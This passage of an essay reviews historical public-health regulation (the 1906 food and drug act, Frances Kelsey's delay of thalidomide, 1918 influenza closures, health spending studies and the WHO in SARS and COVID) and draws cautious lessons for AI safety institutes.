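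Wiley turned this attention into organised support. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) counts more than 100 organisations behind his bill, including women's clubs, the American Medical Association, farmers and the National Board of Trade. Wiley and his colleagues lectured around the country, sent Congress their data and wrote the bill themselves. Joseph Cannon, the powerful Speaker of the House, opposed it but lost his allies one by one, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed the bill on 30 June 1906.

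Carpenter uses the case to explain how an agency gains autonomy, meaning that politicians defer to it even when they would prefer something else. The agency needs a reputation, backed by real ability, for doing something valuable that nobody else can do. It also needs ties to many groups that otherwise have little in common, so that no single party or industry controls its support. Formal powers and money can't replace that reputation and those ties. The Interior Department had more than $100m to spend on irrigating the West, but it wasted the money, and within a decade Congress put its projects under outside review.

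Other historians give Wiley less credit. Coppin and High argue in *The Politics of Purity* that he was secretly allied with companies that would benefit from regulation and wanted the law partly to build up his own bureau. Wood's *The Strategic Use of Public Policy* (2012) shows that many food and drug manufacturers worked to get the act passed. According to the FDA's history, the final push came from *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel describing filthy conditions in the meat-packing industry.

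A law that businesses support can still benefit the public. *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law 2024) surveys research on the state food laws that came before the federal one. State chemists could detect adulteration that shoppers could not, so accurate labels helped both consumers and the makers of traditional foods. States with more of either group were more likely to pass such laws. If the politics of the federal act were similar, Wiley would naturally have had allies in industry. The secrecy that Coppin and High allege is more damaging, because an agency's findings deserve less trust if it is privately helping some of the companies it judges.

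No one can know what would have happened in 1906 without Wiley. Sinclair's novel probably explains why the act passed that year, but a scandal about meat does not explain why Congress also had a bill ready that covered drugs and every other kind of food. Wiley's campaign explains the breadth of that bill much better.

The act gave the bureau less control than its supporters may have expected. Law (2006), in *How do Regulators Regulate?*, finds that the bureau had only a limited ability to enforce the act through deterrence. In 1908 Roosevelt set up a board of scientists under Remsen, which overruled Wiley on sodium benzoate. There is also no good estimate of how many illnesses the act prevented.

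The Bureau of Animal Industry, in the same department, has a better-measured record, but it had the kind of power that Wiley's bureau lacked. It could control the movement of cattle between states and condemn property without paying compensation. Law cites an estimate that the benefits of eliminating Texas fever, a cattle disease, were 9 to 20 times the cost.

Wiley's clearest achievement was therefore the law and the institution that grew from it, the FDA. The agency now directly regulates between a fifth and a quarter of American economic output, according to Law.

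### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

By 1960 the FDA could block the sale of new drugs, a power Wiley never had. A 1938 law required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The agency then had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could sell the drug.

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA in August 1960. In an oral history for the agency, she recalled that about twelve or thirteen medical officers then reviewed new drugs, some of them half-time. The pay was low, and many left to work for drug companies. Within weeks her supervisors gave her thalidomide, a sleeping pill, to review because it looked like an easy case for a beginner. The drug had been on sale since about 1957 in Europe, where doctors also gave out free samples for morning sickness, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis*. The drug company Merrell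 hoped to have it in American shops by Christmas.

To refuse the thalidomide application, Kelsey would have had to prove that the drug was dangerous, and she had no evidence that it was, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. But she could declare the application incomplete and list what was missing. Merrell then had to answer and resubmit, and the 60 days started again. A chemist and a pharmacologist reviewed the application with her, and any one of the three could hold it up by objecting.

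The delay lasted from September 1960 to November 1961:

- **First review:** The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Kelsey thought that most of the 30 or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies.
- **Early 1961:** Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal about painful nerve damage in patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Its representative, Joseph Murray, had seen the letter too but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls.
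- **Spring to September 1961:** If a few months of use could damage an adult's nerves, Kelsey reasoned, the drug might also harm a fetus. Merrell offered to put a warning on the label but would not carry out a study of its use throughout pregnancy.
- **30 November 1961:** Murray told the FDA that the German manufacturer was withdrawing thalidomide because of a possible link to birth defects.

Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 2,500 German babies but only 17 in the United States, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). In about half of the American cases, the mother got the drug abroad. The American count leaves out miscarriages and stillbirths, and Kelsey did not claim that it was complete. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* puts the number of child victims worldwide at about 10,000.

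A rough calculation suggests that the delay prevented about 2,000 injuries. The United States had a little over three times West Germany's population, so at the German rate of injury it would have had about 8,000 victims. But Germans had been able to buy thalidomide for about four years, and Americans would have had only one before the withdrawal, so a fairer guess is 2,000, which is still more than 100 times the actual count.

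Luck played a part. Kelsey said her objections were largely theoretical and the news from Germany surprised her. Merrell had submitted an unusually poor application, perhaps because it expected no trouble with a drug already popular in Europe. Another reviewer might have accepted the warning label. The proof came from countries where the drug had already injured thousands of children. If German doctors had taken another year to link the drug to the injuries, Merrell might well have satisfied the FDA first.

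She could also delay only the sale of thalidomide, not its distribution for trials. Merrell had supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and told some of them not to bother much about keeping records. The FDA did not get the full list of these doctors until 25 April 1962, nearly five months after the German withdrawal, and then had to send people to find the remaining pills.

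News of these trials broke a deadlock in Congress. Senator Estes Kefauver and his allies had spent five or six years fighting for drug reform, and in 1962 Congress passed their amendments unanimously. Companies now had to give the FDA safety information before testing a drug on people, obtain patients' consent and show that the drug worked.

Delaying a drug can also harm patients who need it. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year before the 1962 amendments and about 16 a year after them, and argued that patients lost more than they gained. The number had begun to fall before 1962, and it also fell in other countries, so the law was not the only cause. But his objection is still serious, and it applies to any regulator with the power to delay.

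The thalidomide case is the best evidence that a limited power can matter more than a large budget. Twice as many reviewers might have found the faults in the application sooner, but if they had lacked the power to withhold approval, Merrell could have sold the drug during their review.

### City health officers in the 1918 influenza

When influenza reached American cities in the autumn of 1918, local health departments had no effective vaccine or treatment, but they did have legal authority. With the mayor's support, a health officer could usually close schools, theatres and churches, and isolate the sick.

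Howard Markel and colleagues (2007), in *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918–1919 Influenza Pandemic*, compared 43 cities over 24 weeks. They counted about 115,000 deaths from influenza and pneumonia above the normal level. They also measured how soon each city acted, counting from the day its death rate reached twice the normal level. Every city took some action, and 34 closed schools and banned public gatherings at the same time.

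| City | When measures began | Days in force | Excess deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 11 days before deaths doubled | 73 | 452 |
| St Louis | 1 day before | 143 | 358 |
| Pittsburgh | 7 days after | 53 | 807 |
| Philadelphia | 8 days after | 51 | 748 |

Across all 43 cities, those that acted earlier tended to have a later peak, a lower peak and fewer deaths overall. Earlier action correlated strongly with a later peak (0.74, where 1 is a perfect match) but more weakly with fewer total deaths (0.37), so timing accounted for only about 14% of the differences in how the cities ranked on deaths. Cities that kept their measures in force for longer also had fewer deaths.

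Cities were not randomly assigned to act early or late, unlike the workplaces that California's regulator later chose at random for inspection. The epidemic generally hit the east coast first, so cities further west had more warning and may have faced a weaker virus. Both would make early action look more effective than it was. John Barry, who wrote a well-known history of the pandemic, disputed the evidence that New York had really enforced isolation and quarantine. His objection matters because New York's early start was an important example in the study.

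The economist Robert Barro reanalysed the cities in 2020 and found that the measures reduced the peak death rate relative to the average, but that their effect on total deaths was small and could have been due to chance. He thought this was probably because most cities kept the measures up for only about a month. In another 2007 study, of 17 cities, Richard Hatchett and colleagues found that those that took several measures early had peak death rates about half as high as the others. Their total deaths were only about 20% lower, and the evidence for that difference was weaker.

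The measures probably flattened the epidemic, which was valuable when hospitals were full. It is less certain that they saved many lives overall, since a person who avoided infection in October could still catch the disease in January. The cities that did best also depended on officials willing to close businesses before many people had died, which takes political courage more than money.

### Local health spending and deaths

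The best-known evidence on funding is more recent. In *Evidence Links Increases in Public Health Spending to Declines in Preventable Deaths*, Glen Mays and Sharla Smith (2011) followed nearly 3,000 local health agencies from 1993 to 2005. For each 10% increase in spending, infant mortality was 6.9% lower, and deaths were 3.2% lower from heart disease, 1.4% lower from diabetes and 1.1% lower from cancer.

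They estimate that a 10% increase would cost an average metropolitan area about $312,000 a year. Achieving the same reduction in heart deaths with family doctors would take 27 more of them and cost about 17 times as much.

A simple comparison of spending and deaths would mislead, because places with more sick people may spend more on health, and rich places may both spend more and have residents who live longer. Mays and Smith tried to avoid this problem by using differences in how agencies are run, such as whether a local board of health makes policy. This works only if a board's sole connection to deaths is through the agency's budget. That is a strong assumption, because a community with an active board may also have better clinics or stricter smoking rules, and the estimated effect of spending would then include their effects.

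The size of the result is another reason for caution. Local agencies were spending only around $40 per person a year, so it would mean that about $4 more per person, a 10% increase, cut infant deaths by almost 7%. Timothy Brown's 2014 study of California counties used a different method and found that an extra $10 per person prevented about nine deaths per 100,000 people, a little over 1% of all deaths. This supports the claim that the spending saves lives, but suggests a smaller effect.

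Mays and Smith did not claim that money was enough. They concluded that lasting improvements would also require agencies to work better.

### The World Health Organization in 2003 and 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot order a country to do anything, and in 2003 its rules required countries to report only outbreaks of cholera, plague and yellow fever. A new lung disease, later named SARS, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China did not report it to the WHO until February 2003.

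The WHO issued a global alert about SARS on 12 March 2003. In April it advised travellers to postpone non-essential trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong, and later to Beijing, Toronto and other places. No treaty gave it this role, but travellers, airlines and companies followed the advice. It also connected 11 laboratories in nine countries, which identified the virus within a month by sharing samples and results.

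During the 2003 SARS outbreak, Gro Harlem Brundtland, the WHO's director-general, publicly criticised China for not seeking help sooner. On 20 April the Chinese government admitted that Beijing had about nine times as many cases as it had previously reported, and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. The WHO deserves only part of the credit, because a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, had already told journalists about hidden cases.

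On 5 July the WHO declared the outbreak contained, after about 8,100 cases and 774 deaths. The biology of the disease helped a great deal, because SARS patients mostly infected others after they had become visibly ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time. Christophe Fraser and colleagues showed in 2004 why this made SARS much easier to control than influenza. National governments isolated the patients and traced their contacts, and the WHO's main contribution was probably getting them to start sooner.

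The WHO's warnings were costly for the places they named. Canadian officials protested about the advice on Toronto, and the WHO withdrew it after a week. But the organisation came out of the crisis with a stronger reputation, and in 2005 its members agreed to new rules. Countries must now report a possible international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it, and the WHO may act on reports from unofficial sources. Countries that fail to report face no penalties.

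COVID-19 exposed this weakness. The WHO noticed reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked China for details the next day. Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by early January, but nobody published it until the 11th. On 14 January the WHO repeated a Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the disease spread between people. On the 20th China confirmed that it did. In recordings that the Associated Press later obtained, WHO officials complained privately that China was withholding data, while publicly they praised its openness in the hope of getting more data.

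The WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent panel concluded the following year that it could have done so by 22 January, but also found that many countries did very little in the month after the declaration. An earlier warning might therefore have changed less than the WHO's critics suppose. People could also spread the virus before they felt ill, so the methods that had stopped SARS were much less effective.

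Member states also control most of the WHO's money. Their compulsory dues provided less than a fifth of its budget, and most of the rest was voluntary and tied to purposes the donors chose. The United States, its largest donor, suspended payments in April 2020 and gave notice that it would leave. President Biden reversed that decision, but President Trump ordered another withdrawal in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. Because the WHO depends on governments for both information and money, it has good reason to avoid offending them.

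### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference between public health and AI safety is location. St Louis could protect its residents by closing its own theatres, whatever Philadelphia did. A state cannot alter an AI model that runs in a data centre elsewhere. It can restrict access, but people easily get round a partial block, as they did in Italy with DeepSeek. The closest equivalent to what St Louis did is repairing local defences, as Australia did when it closed its Medicare statistics portal. This limits the damage an agent can do there but does not change the agent itself.

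AI bodies can therefore learn very little from the 1918 and spending studies. Both studies measure agencies that could act directly on the health of people nearby. Mays and Smith's results don't justify the conclusion that 10% more money for an AI safety institute would produce a similar drop in harm.

Wiley and Kelsey are closer parallels, because they dealt with companies that could lobby, sue and withhold evidence. But they had easier access to the product than AI institutes do. A government chemist could buy food from any grocer, while an AI institute can do the same with a model only once it is publicly available. Kelsey did not need Merrell's goodwill, since the company could not sell thalidomide without submitting its evidence to her agency.

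Health bodies could also count the harm. Doctors recorded deaths in 1918, and thalidomide caused an injury so rare and visible that the cluster of cases stood out. AI bodies seldom have such counts, so researchers have no equivalent of the 43-city comparison or of Peltzman's figures. The losses from a delay are therefore as hard to show as the benefits.

Finally, thalidomide was the same drug in 1961 as in 1957, so evidence from Germany applied fully in America. AI developers, by contrast, replace their leading models every few months. A 14-month delay would outlast the model, and people's experience with an older model would be only a rough guide to the new one. If every country held the new model back, nobody would learn from its use, and the evidence would have to come from tests.

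Wiley and Kelsey are also a biased sample, because people still write about them because they succeeded. Many other officials with similar means may have achieved nothing, so these cases show how a weak body can succeed but not how often one does.

### Lessons that survive the differences

The most useful lesson for AI from Kelsey's case is that the rule for incomplete evidence matters. Merrell had to wait when its evidence was incomplete, but an AI developer can normally launch. Even the EU AI Office has to wait for the launch, and the proposed FRONTIER Act would allow a suspension only after a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A rule closer to Kelsey's would let a testing body delay a launch, for a limited time and with written reasons, when a developer had not supplied the required evidence. This would need few staff, because the developer would have to do the missing work.

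Such a rule would have far more effect in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, than in a small country. American officials could hold a model back from everyone, whereas a small country could delay it only for its own residents, unless its market was large enough to affect the developer's plans. The rule would also have to cover a developer's own testing, because thalidomide reached more than 1,000 doctors before approval and many of the AI incidents of 2026 happened before release.

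Carpenter's account of reputation also still applies to AI safety bodies, because it does not depend on the kind of harm. An agency has to show that it can do something others cannot, which is difficult if it is not allowed to publish. UK AISI has built a reputation through its public reports on Mythos and Astra, while CAISSI has had little chance to do so since June 2026. Neither has anything like Wiley's coalition. Hospitals, banks and the volunteers who maintain public software have something to lose from AI attacks, and could be useful allies for a body that now depends heavily on ministers and developers.

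The WHO's experience suggests that a public warning works best when the body has sources that the subject of the warning does not control. In 2003 the WHO had reports from doctors and journalists as well as governments. AI bodies could get similar reports from whistleblowers, victims of attacks and one another. They would also have to be willing to name a developer, as Brundtland named China, which will be hard for a body that needs permission from that developer to test its next model.

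New powers tended to follow a scandal, in 1906, 1962 and 2005, but a scandal alone was not enough. Congress acted quickly in 1962 partly because Kefauver had already spent years preparing for reform. An AI body with no power to make rules can do similar preparation cheaply by recording what went wrong, working out which power would have prevented it and having draft legislation ready.
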